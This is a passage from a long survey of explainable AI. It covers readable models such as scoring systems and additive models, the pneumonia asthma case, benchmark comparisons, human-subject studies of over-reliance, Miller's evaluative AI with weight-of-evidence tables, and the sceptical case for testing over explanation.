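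A rule model can be long and still give short explanations. A bank might refuse a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as a short credit history combined with a bad past debt. The applicant only needs to see one condition that applies to them, because that condition alone is enough for a refusal.

A *scoring system* adds up small whole numbers. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. RiskSLIM, another program that Rudin describes, learns them by choosing whole-number points $b_j$ between −10 and 10 to minimise

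$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Bigl(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_jx_{ij}}\Bigr)+\lambda\sum_j\mathbf{1}[b_j\neq0]$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is input $j$ for person $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the outcome. The first term penalises poor risk estimates and the second penalises each input used. For example, one five-line system predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds a point for two or more earlier arrests and a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts a point for release at 40 or over. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50%, and 2 means 73.1%. Fitting an ordinary statistical model and rounding its coefficients would be easier, but Rudin says this tends to give inaccurate systems.

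### Additive models and the asthma rule

A *generalized additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds up the readings. The version that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* also allows terms for pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

$E[y]$ is the expected outcome, and $g$ converts it to a scale on which the terms can sensibly be added, usually the log of the odds for a yes-or-no outcome. A person can read each $f_j$ as a graph and each $f_{ij}$ as a heat map. In the loan example, the 14 points that SHAP had to divide between income and debts would appear as a pair term of −14, which shows that they come from the combination of the two. The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), a widely used model of this type, learns its curves from many small decision trees, as *FlagGAM* (2026) describes.

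Caruana and colleagues applied their model to a problem that an earlier project had failed to solve. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The most accurate models the researchers tried were neural networks. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum.

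A rule-learning program trained on data from pneumonia patients produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

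The researchers assumed the neural network had learned the same thing. They knew ways to correct the network for asthma, but they did not know what else it might have learned. They therefore chose logistic regression, where they could simply change the weight on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model included 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. Its graphs showed the asthma effect and others like it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients too got care earlier. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern, but nobody noticed because the rule learner had not found it. An expert can correct such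 a pattern in the additive model by deleting the term or redrawing its curve.

Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here. The additive model had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression, although the comparison did not include a new neural network. Test accuracy could not have exposed the asthma problem, because the test patients had received the same care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) notes that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under normal care. It becomes dangerous only when it guides treatment, and a reader has to know how hospitals treat asthma to see why. The same reader would probably miss a misleading curve that looks medically sensible.

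### The Rashomon set

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tables with meaningful columns, such as income or missed payments. Some of her evidence comes from her own projects. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. By reading the results, the team found faulty data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that opaque and readable models performed equally well on FICO's data.

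To explain why this might happen often, she points to the *Rashomon set*, which takes its name from a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

Several models may have errors within an accepted margin of the lowest, and a limited amount of data often cannot separate them. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one.

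This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Rudin offers it as a theory and says such models may be hard to find. Two models in the set can also be equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular applicant, so when the bank chooses between them, it also decides who gets a loan.

### What the benchmarks show

Individual comparisons give mixed results on whether readable models are less accurate. In a test on 88,413 survey respondents, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a score of 0.8430 for an EBM and 0.8439 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree model. The difference is well within the 0.005 margin set in advance. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that an opaque model outperformed an additive one, with an AUC of 0.917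 against 0.900, and describes the difference as a real loss. It also found that explanations of the opaque model lost little of what the additive model would have shown, which supports the case for post-hoc explanation.

The evidence from credit scoring, the bank's own field, is just as mixed. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes lenders facing a trade-off between logistic regression and more accurate tree ensembles. The FICO contest suggests that part of the accuracy gap comes from comparing opaque models with the oldest readable ones. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues tested newer additive models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (2025). In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues regard the results as strong evidence against the trade-off.

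Broader evidence comes from *TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the *TabArena* ranking of 99 entries on 51 datasets as of October 2026. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91% (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). Elo ratings don't measure the size of a win, so the last column gives how much lower the best method's error was, on average across datasets.

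| Method | Type | Elo | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Opaque, foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned | Opaque, boosted trees | 1,410 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned | Readable, additive | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost, default settings | Opaque, boosted trees | 1,209 | 20.8% |
| Linear model, tuned | Readable, weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

The tuned entries each combine several versions of the model. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read, scores 1,220.

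By these ratings, tuned LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, though usually by a modest margin, judging by the last column. Rudin's premise was therefore roughly right for additive models and wrong for plain weighted sums in 2023, when boosted trees were the standard choice for tables. Opaque models have since widened their lead with *tabular foundation models*, which train in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables, then take a new table as context and predict from it without further training. These models hold the top ten places, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets.

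An average over 51 datasets does not show which model to use in a particular case, so a bank has to compare the models on its own loans. In the cardiovascular study, TabICL, an earlier foundation model, scored 0.8440, only 0.001 more than the EBM. TabICL took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor to make predictions for the same people that the EBM processed in a tenth of a second.

It would also have to try several readable models. Billa and colleagues compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's properties did not predict which method would do best on it.

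The EBM's results may also overstate how accurate readable models are, because an EBM is not always easy to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that an EBM's curves and heat maps are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts every pair term to a simple smooth shape. On six datasets, it matched the accuracy of ordinary additive models and came close to that of models with unrestricted pair terms. Making the model easier to read may therefore sacrifice little accuracy, though six datasets is a small sample.

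### Images and language

A rule list about pixels would be useless because a pixel, unlike a column in a table, has no meaning by itself. In a *concept bottleneck model*, a neural network first estimates concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape. A simple model then predicts the species from those estimates alone. Unlike TCAV, which looks for concepts in a finished network, a bottleneck model has to use them. If the model mistakes a grey wing for a brown one, a birdwatcher can correct the concept and see whether the prediction changes.

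However, someone has to label the concepts in the training pictures, and the model is less accurate if the list of concepts omits something important. The stage that turns pixels into concepts is still opaque. A concept's score can also reflect things its name doesn't suggest, as when a "brown wing" score varies with the background.

Rudin prefers *prototype networks*, which compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. It computes the label from a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they derive from. A viewer can see which parts the network matched, but the network learns its measure of similarity, and people can't read that measure the way they read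 a rule.

In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer readable models where feasible. But they acknowledge that large language models have no known readable form, which often leaves post-hoc methods as the only tools available. The claim that readable models are equally accurate is therefore untested for text generation, because there is no readable model to compare.

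### The apartment experiments

Even a very simple model can mislead the people who read it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were nearly the same in every condition, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

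In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-input model's weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better by copying the model.

Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and so priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the error less than people who could not, so seeing how the model worked increased over-reliance. A second experiment with prices closer to the US median gave the same result.

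In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and seeing its weights no longer made their corrections worse. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a warning that the apartment was unusual. Seeing the weights again made people's corrections worse if they got no warning, but made no significant difference if they did.

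These results do not refute Rudin, because the experiments did not compare a readable model with an opaque one that came with explanations. Every participant had the same kind of model, with its workings shown or hidden. The participants were also laypeople recruited online who judged one apartment after another, whereas Rudin's case rests largely on experts who inspect a model before anyone relies on it, as the doctors and researchers did with the asthma term. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues benefited from such inspection themselves when they designed the misleading apartments by reading the weights and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price.

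The experiments give reason to doubt that loan officers will catch more mistakes if they can see the scorecard. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, flagging unusual cases automatically, and having people make their own estimate first.

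## Fitting explanations to the person who asks: the case from social science

Advocates of post-hoc methods and of readable models both start from the model and look for a way to show it to people. A third group starts from the person who wants the explanation. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. They adapted this criticism from the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed programs on programmers who design for people like themselves. If they are right, the engineer who knows the bank's model best is a poor judge of what will make sense to an applicant.

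As a check, Miller and colleagues went through a reading list compiled for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers on the subject, only one derived its method from research on how people explain things, and four tested their explanations on people. The sample is small, and they call it only illustrative. They also concede that a team can do without the social sciences if it runs enough experiments of its own, as the inventors of LIME did.

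### Four findings about everyday explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It separates identifying the causes of an event from explaining the event to someone. Feature attributions only identify causes. Four findings from the literature describe what explaining to someone involves.

The finding Miller stresses most is that explanations are *contrastive*. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, though they often don't state the alternative. Philosophers call what happened the *fact* and the expected alternative the *foil*. If Elizabeth opens the door because she is hot, that explains why she opened it instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, which would also have cooled her down.

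An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may have any of three foils in mind:

- The applicant expected a loan. The answer might be that their debts are too high for their income.
- A neighbour with the same income got a loan. The answer might be that the neighbour owes less.
- The bank lent to the applicant last year. The answer might be that they have missed a payment since.

The model and the score are the same in all three cases. The counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues always use "the bank lends" as the foil, so they suit the first applicant better than the other two.

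Knowing the foil also makes explaining easier, because only the differences between fact and foil matter. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders and insects. An explanation of why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle" can cite the eight legs and ignore the eyes and wings. But this explanation depends on the foil, which people often don't state. Miller suggests asking them for it, or inferring it from what they would have found unusual.

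Explanations are also selective. An event has countless causes, but people expect to hear one or two. They tend to pick causes that are abnormal, close to the event, or under somebody's control. A loan officer would therefore mention last month's missed payment before ten years of steady work. Selecting causes also introduces bias. Miller and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people disproportionately favoured simple explanations over more probable ones.

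Third, *probabilities* alone seldom satisfy anyone. Suppose the officer says that 70% of people with similar debts fail to repay. That may justify the refusal, but the applicant still doesn't know why such debts lead to default. Miller argues that a statistic needs a cause behind it, for example that the repayments would take half the applicant's income. This is hard for a bank, because its model may have learned only that debts and default go together. Any cause the bank gave would then be its own belief rather than something the model computed.

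Finally, explanation is *social*. The person explaining adjusts to what the listener already seems to know, and both follow rules of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out, such as saying only what is relevant and no more than necessary. The listener can also ask follow-up questions. In Miller's example, the user then asks how the program counted the legs, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why it didn't consider an octopus. The answers come from the picture, the training data and the purpose of the program, so a single heatmap could not supply all three.

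Most of this research studied people explaining things to other people. Miller infers that people will want the same kind of explanation from machines, partly because they tend to attribute human traits to machines. This is a reasonable starting point, but it needs testing with real users of real systems.

### Bluster and Prudence

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, went further and questioned whether a system should recommend an answer at all. He describes two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. When Miller asked over 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster. An informal poll is weak evidence, and Miller expects people to avoid the extra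 work that Prudence involves.

Most explainable AI resembles Bluster. Miller now extends this criticism to contrastive explanation when it supports a recommendation, because it gives reasons for the recommended option and against the others, but omits reasons against the recommended option and for the others. His alternative, *evaluative AI*, gives evidence for and against each option a person is considering. It may rule out unlikely options but need not choose among the rest.

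The argument rests on *abductive inference*, which the philosopher Charles Peirce described as reasoning from an observation to its likely cause. A doctor notices a surprising symptom, thinks of diseases that could produce it, looks for evidence that distinguishes them, and accepts the best candidate until new evidence turns up. When a computer suggests a diagnosis, the doctor also has to work out why the computer chose it. Ordinary explanations help with that, but Miller wants software to help the doctor find the cause of the symptom, since the doctor's job is to diagnose the patient.

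He also cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, but those who kept an open mind did little better. The best trainees committed to a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. A tool like Prudence would supply that evidence.

Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back as evidence in favour. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against that diagnosis. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way.

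He limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. For quick, minor or mass decisions, a recommendation may work better. The proposal fits a loan officer assessing one unusual business loan, but not one handling hundreds of small applications a day. It fits a rejected applicant even less, who is not choosing between options for the bank but still needs to know why it refused the loan.

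### How to weigh evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of evaluative AI on *weight of evidence*, a measure of how strongly one observation supports a hypothesis. For a hypothesis $h$, the weight $W$ of an observation is

$$W=\log\frac{P(\text{observation}\mid h\text{ true})}{P(\text{observation}\mid h\text{ false})}$$

Here $h$ is false when one of the other hypotheses is true. The fraction compares how likely the observation is if $h$ is true with how likely it is if $h$ is false. A positive result supports $h$, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the observation makes no difference.

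Suppose a patient has lost their sense of smell and has Covid, influenza or pneumonia, each equally likely before we consider the symptom. In this invented example, 60% of Covid patients, 20% of influenza patients and 10% of pneumonia patients lose their sense of smell. If the patient doesn't have Covid, the chance of the symptom is the average of 20% and 10%, or 15%. The weight for Covid is therefore $\log(0.60/0.15)=\log 4$, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. The same calculation gives −0.56 for influenza and −1.39 for pneumonia.

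Now add chest pain, which affects 20% of Covid patients, 10% of influenza patients and 60% of pneumonia patients.

| Hypothesis | Loss of smell | Chest pain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | +1.39 | −0.56 | +0.83 |
| Influenza | −0.56 | −1.39 | −1.95 |
| Pneumonia | −1.39 | +1.39 | 0.00 |

A doctor can see that Covid is the leading diagnosis and that chest pain is the reason to doubt it. Le and colleagues also let the user multiply each weight by an importance value. If a skin-cancer tool treats dense hair as evidence, a dermatologist can set the importance of hair to zero.

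Adding the weights is exact only if there are just two hypotheses and the symptoms are independent among patients with the same illness. With three hypotheses, the sum is an approximation. If the two symptoms are independent within each illness, their true combined weight for Covid is $\log 3$, or 1.10, while the sum is 0.83. The ranking is the same here, but a user who adds up the numbers on the screen will not always get the model's answer.

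The method also works on images. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) combines it with concepts that a network detects in skin pictures, such as irregular pigmentation. On 140 test pictures, one version of the tool was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was built on. The researchers left for later work the question of whether the tool helps dermatologists.

### Tests on house prices and word puzzles

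Critics of evaluative AI expect it to require more effort and to cause *under-reliance*, where people reject a model's output when it is right. Le and colleagues tested for both by asking 302 people recruited online to judge whether the prices of twelve American houses were low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw that evidence with the prediction hidden, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels. The model was wrong for half of the houses.

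| What people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. People who saw all the evidence did best and took no longer than the others, at about 18 minutes. But anyone who gave every answer a confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten the average of all three groups.

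The critics were partly right about under-reliance, which was about seven points higher with the full evidence than with a recommendation. In this experiment, a drop of about 21 points in over-reliance more than made up for that. But the model was wrong unusually often. If it had been right on 80% of the houses and people had agreed with it at the same rates, the group with recommendations would have done slightly better, even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction had found the right price. A bank with a very accurate model may therefore do worse by hiding its predictions.

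In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those with the full evidence referred to it more often than the other groups, and noticed when two prices were about equally well supported. The evidence could also mislead them. For one expensive house it favoured "medium", and everyone in this group chose that price.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some groups had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and one had no AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who got a plain recommendation. This gives some support to the worry about effort, which the house-price experiment did not bear out.

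Benk and Miller argue that accuracy hides a difference in how people decide. They measured how much evidence people required before accepting a theme:

$$c=-\tfrac12\bigl[Z(H)+Z(F)\bigr]$$

$H$ is the share of real themes a person accepted, $F$ is the share of false ones, and $Z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A higher $c$ means a stricter standard. A plain recommendation lowered $c$ by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. Knowing more about the task did not prevent the shift.

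Whether the shift is harmful depends on the task. At $c=0$, people miss real themes as often as they accept false ones. Participants' baseline was 1.16, strict enough that a recommendation moved them closer to neutral. For a police analyst matching suspects, the use Benk and Miller have in mind, a lower standard could lead to more false accusations.

In response to the worry about effort, Miller says people may engage more with a tool that leaves them in control, though he admits they may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. The results in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) are somewhat encouraging. About two-thirds of participants opened every document supplied as evidence on an AI's claims, and people relied less on the AI when they used the evidence. It probably helped that the documents appeared right beside the claim. People could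 also read these sources for themselves, whereas weights of evidence come from the model under scrutiny.

### Predicting cerebral palsy in a Norwegian hospital

These experiments used laypeople. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, notes how little is known about such support for experts doing real work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) is a rare study of such experts. For 18 months, the researchers followed a team whose model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the model on nine infants but, for ethical reasons, saw its estimate only after deciding on each infant's care.

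The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they wanted, but got no useful answer. They then showed the clinicians only a risk percentage and waited for questions. For the first infant, the model's estimate matched the clinicians' judgment, and nobody asked anything. For the second, the model estimated the risk at 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked whether she could see the information the model had used.

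The team had seen the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a few seconds of video until they all saw the same sign, so it added a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch. The third infant's estimated risk rose near the end of the video. The clinicians replayed that part, noticed a clenched fist, and judged it harmless in the absence of other signs. The model gave the eighth infant a risk of 76%, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. They watched the video again and did a further assessment. They kept their conclusion but decided to monitor the child more closely.

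The developers had expected to need methods like SHAP and LIME, but the clinicians never asked how the model worked. They wanted to compare its estimate with their own. This supports Miller's view of what experts need. However, the system gave one estimate and no separate evidence against it, so it was not purely evaluative AI.

The study shows that the clinicians came to trust and use the system, but it doesn't show that their diagnoses improved, and nine infants would be too few to tell. Two of the researchers were also participants, and one may profit from the system. Sporsem and colleagues themselves warn of an illusion of understanding. The graph shows when the estimated risk rose but not why, so the clinicians were guessing when they attributed the rise to a clenched fist. People who see their own reasoning in a model may trust it too much.

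### Explanations that please their audience

A more basic objection is that an explanation designed around its listener may stop being faithful to the model. Miller's 2017 review gives this objection some support. He writes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, persuading them could sometimes matter more than giving the true cause, and a less likely but more convincing explanation might be better. A bank could use that reasoning to blame an applicant's debts for a low score that was due to their postcode. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) connects selective explanation with research on how people manage the impressions they make, and with the ethical problems of doing so.

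One reply is that the bank can tailor its explanation without making anything up, by choosing from the inputs that changed the score those relevant to the applicant's question. This rules out false explanations but not self-serving ones, because the bank could still mention the debts and leave out the postcode. Even an honest selection leaves out detail. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a permanent trade-off between making an explanation easy to understand and making it accurate and complete.

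Evaluative AI shows the evidence for and against each option without recommending one, which reduces the pressure to make explanations persuasive. But the evidence may still not reflect how the system reached its results. To make it faithful, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose building the system as a network of arguments. In their medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. Each argument and each link has a weight, and the system uses these weights to calculate the strength of every treatment. An explanation drawn from the network is faithful by definition, because the network produced the result. A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add an argument and see how the result changes.

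The guarantee covers only the network. If someone has given a cough too much weight, the explanation will accurately reflect that mistake, and the treatment may still be wrong. The system also ranks the treatments, and Miller warned in 2023 that showing people which option is most likely could fix their attention on it, much as a recommendation does. Yin and colleagues reply that the ranking is not a final decision. Their position paper does not test the design on users.

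They count only a handful of evaluative systems so far, including one in which a language model writes the evidence for and against. A doctor who tells such a system what they suspect may get agreement when they need evidence against their suspicion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) measured how many of a clinician's own diagnoses and next steps language models repeated after reading that clinician's reasoning, and found that the reasoning could steer the models towards bad advice as well as good.

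## Testing systems instead of explaining them: the case against explainability

Supporters of post-hoc methods, readable models and evaluative AI disagree about what to show people, but they all assume that people need some account of how a model works or what evidence it used. Sceptics doubt this. They would have the bank show that its scores predict repayment and treat applicants fairly, and leave the model's workings to its engineers. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

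1. People want explanations for further ends, such as catching errors, detecting bias and knowing when to trust a model.
2. Tests, audits and trials can check directly whether a model is accurate and fair, and so whether it deserves trust.
3. Current explanations do not reliably serve these ends, and can reassure people who ought to be worried.
4. Researchers and companies should therefore put their effort into testing.

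At the bank, an analyst could measure accuracy by comparing past scores with actual repayments. An auditor could check whether equally reliable borrowers from different neighbourhoods get different scores. Neither needs to know how the model computes a score.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London used medicine to argue for this view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. They were justified in prescribing both drugs because they had evidence that the drugs helped.

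London adds that relying on plausible explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer and died more often than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

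London sees a place for explanation in some fields. Structural engineers, for example, can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the causes involved. Doctors know far fewer of the causes of disease, so he would have them rely on testing. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when nobody has shown that its benefits outweigh the extra missed diagnoses. Under his proposal, regulators would approve a system for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would test it on data from varied settings and then in a trial against current practice, and audits would continue after its release.

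London applies this to the pneumonia model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk of death. He argues that the model was right about what happens under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide whom to admit, because nobody had validated it for that task. Limiting the model to validated uses would have protected the patients if hospitals had respected the limit. But if a hospital had tried to validate it for admissions by letting it decide whom to send home, the trial could have exposed the problem only by denying asthmatic patients intensive care. Researchers found the problem without putting anyone at risk, by reading the rule that linked asthma to a lower risk of death.

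### Vague goals and medical heatmaps

In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan challenged the idea that opaque models pose a distinct problem. She argued that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. An engineer cannot tell when a lending model has become interpretable, but can measure whether it still marks down reliable borrowers for their postcode. This advantage is limited because people also disagree about what counts as fair, and an auditor has to choose a definition before measuring anything.

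In medicine, sceptics mainly criticise the heatmap, which shows which parts of an image influenced a model but not what the model detected there. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues criticised such explanations in 2021. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Ghassemi co-wrote, cites that article for the point that people have to decide what an explanation means and tend to choose a favourable reading. A doctor who sees a bright patch over a lung assumes that the model responded to whatever the doctor would have noticed. The paper also cites the article for the complaint that most explanations come with no guarantee of performance and rarely undergo proper testing.

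In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians examined heatmaps from a network that infers a patient's sex from a recording of the heart's electrical activity, a task doctors do not know how to do. The physicians could not identify any clinically meaningful part of the signal that the network consistently responded to. The researchers suspect that maps of an averaged heartbeat would be clearer than maps of a ten-second recording, so part of the problem may be fixable.

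Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports another comparison, in which heatmaps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. Doctors should therefore not use such maps to find disease. The maps may still have represented the networks accurately, since the networks may have relied on other parts of the image.

### Two papers from 2023

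*Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (Rozario and Čevora, 2023) draws on experience at a consultancy that builds AI systems. The consultancy often shared explanations with clients to increase trust. Some clients then preferred to use the explanation instead of the model because it was simpler and matched their existing beliefs, even though it was much less accurate. Others assumed that the inputs listed in the explanation were causes. The paper gives no figures, so it is impossible to tell how common these reactions were.

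They also worry that developers could deliberately misuse explanations. Explanation methods often disagree about the same output, so a developer can present one that doesn't reveal a bias. The critics would replace explanations with rigorous validation, and ask companies to share their code and training data so outsiders can repeat the tests. For a bank, sharing training data would be a larger demand than explaining a score, because the data are its customers' financial records.

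*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) starts with the purposes that giving reasons serves in law. An official who has to justify a refusal is likely to consider it more carefully. The person refused can use the reasons to contest the decision. Giving reasons also treats people as able to judge for themselves and makes them more willing to accept the official's authority.

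Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations of AI outputs mostly fail to do the same:

- **Better decisions:** a model does not become more careful because separate software will explain its output.
- **Contesting a decision:** attribution methods give experts a clue to investigate, which a layperson can seldom use. The bank and the applicant also want different things, so the bank has a motive to choose a vague or flattering account.
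- **Respect:** it is unclear whether a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy.
- **Authority:** here explanations work too well. People comply more readily with a computer's request when it comes with an empty justification, and language models write convincing reasons for wrong answers.

To support the last point, they cite a 2017 survey of several decades of research on explanation, which showed that work on making systems transparent had levelled off, while work on increasing users' trust and persuading them had grown sharply.

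Their argument about better decisions treats the model as the only decision-maker. People at the bank choose its inputs and set the pass mark, and a manager who expects to have to tell applicants about the postcode may leave it out. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention this kind of influence and say it is probably small, but they offer no evidence. They also concede that they have no alternative to propose.

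### The proxy model paradox

Afroogh and colleagues make the most ambitious case against explainability. They list thirteen faults in the field, including two paradoxes, and argue that reforms cannot repair it. Their criticism applies to post-hoc explanations meant to win end users' trust, not to readable models, so it is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

One paradox is that explanations accurate enough to describe a complex model are too complicated for users, while explanations that users can follow are incomplete or false. The other, which they call the proxy model paradox, is supposed to show that the whole approach contradicts itself. Let $M_1$ be the opaque model and $M_2$ the simpler model that explains it. They write $P$ for the set of all explaining models that leave something out of $M_1$'s computation or get it wrong, and consider both possibilities:

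- If $M_2$ is not in $P$, it makes $M_1$ fully understandable. Then $M_1$ is no longer a black box, and nobody needs the explanation.
- If $M_2$ is in $P$, the relation between $M_2$ and $M_1$ is itself opaque, so a third model $M_3$ has to explain it. Either $M_3$ is complete, which makes the explanations unnecessary, or it needs an $M_4$, and so on without end.

They compare this to Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that do not contain themselves would have to both contain itself and not contain itself. An explanation that makes a model fully understandable creates no such contradiction. It has succeeded, and the bank can then use the simpler model, as Rudin would advise.

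The infinite series does not follow either, because people can find out how far an explanation departs from a model without building a third one. They can run both on the same inputs. In the loan example, LIME's weighted sum can be compared with the model's actual scores:

| Income | Debts | Model's score | LIME's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 60 | 67.9 |
| Applicant's | Reference | 50 | 47.4 |
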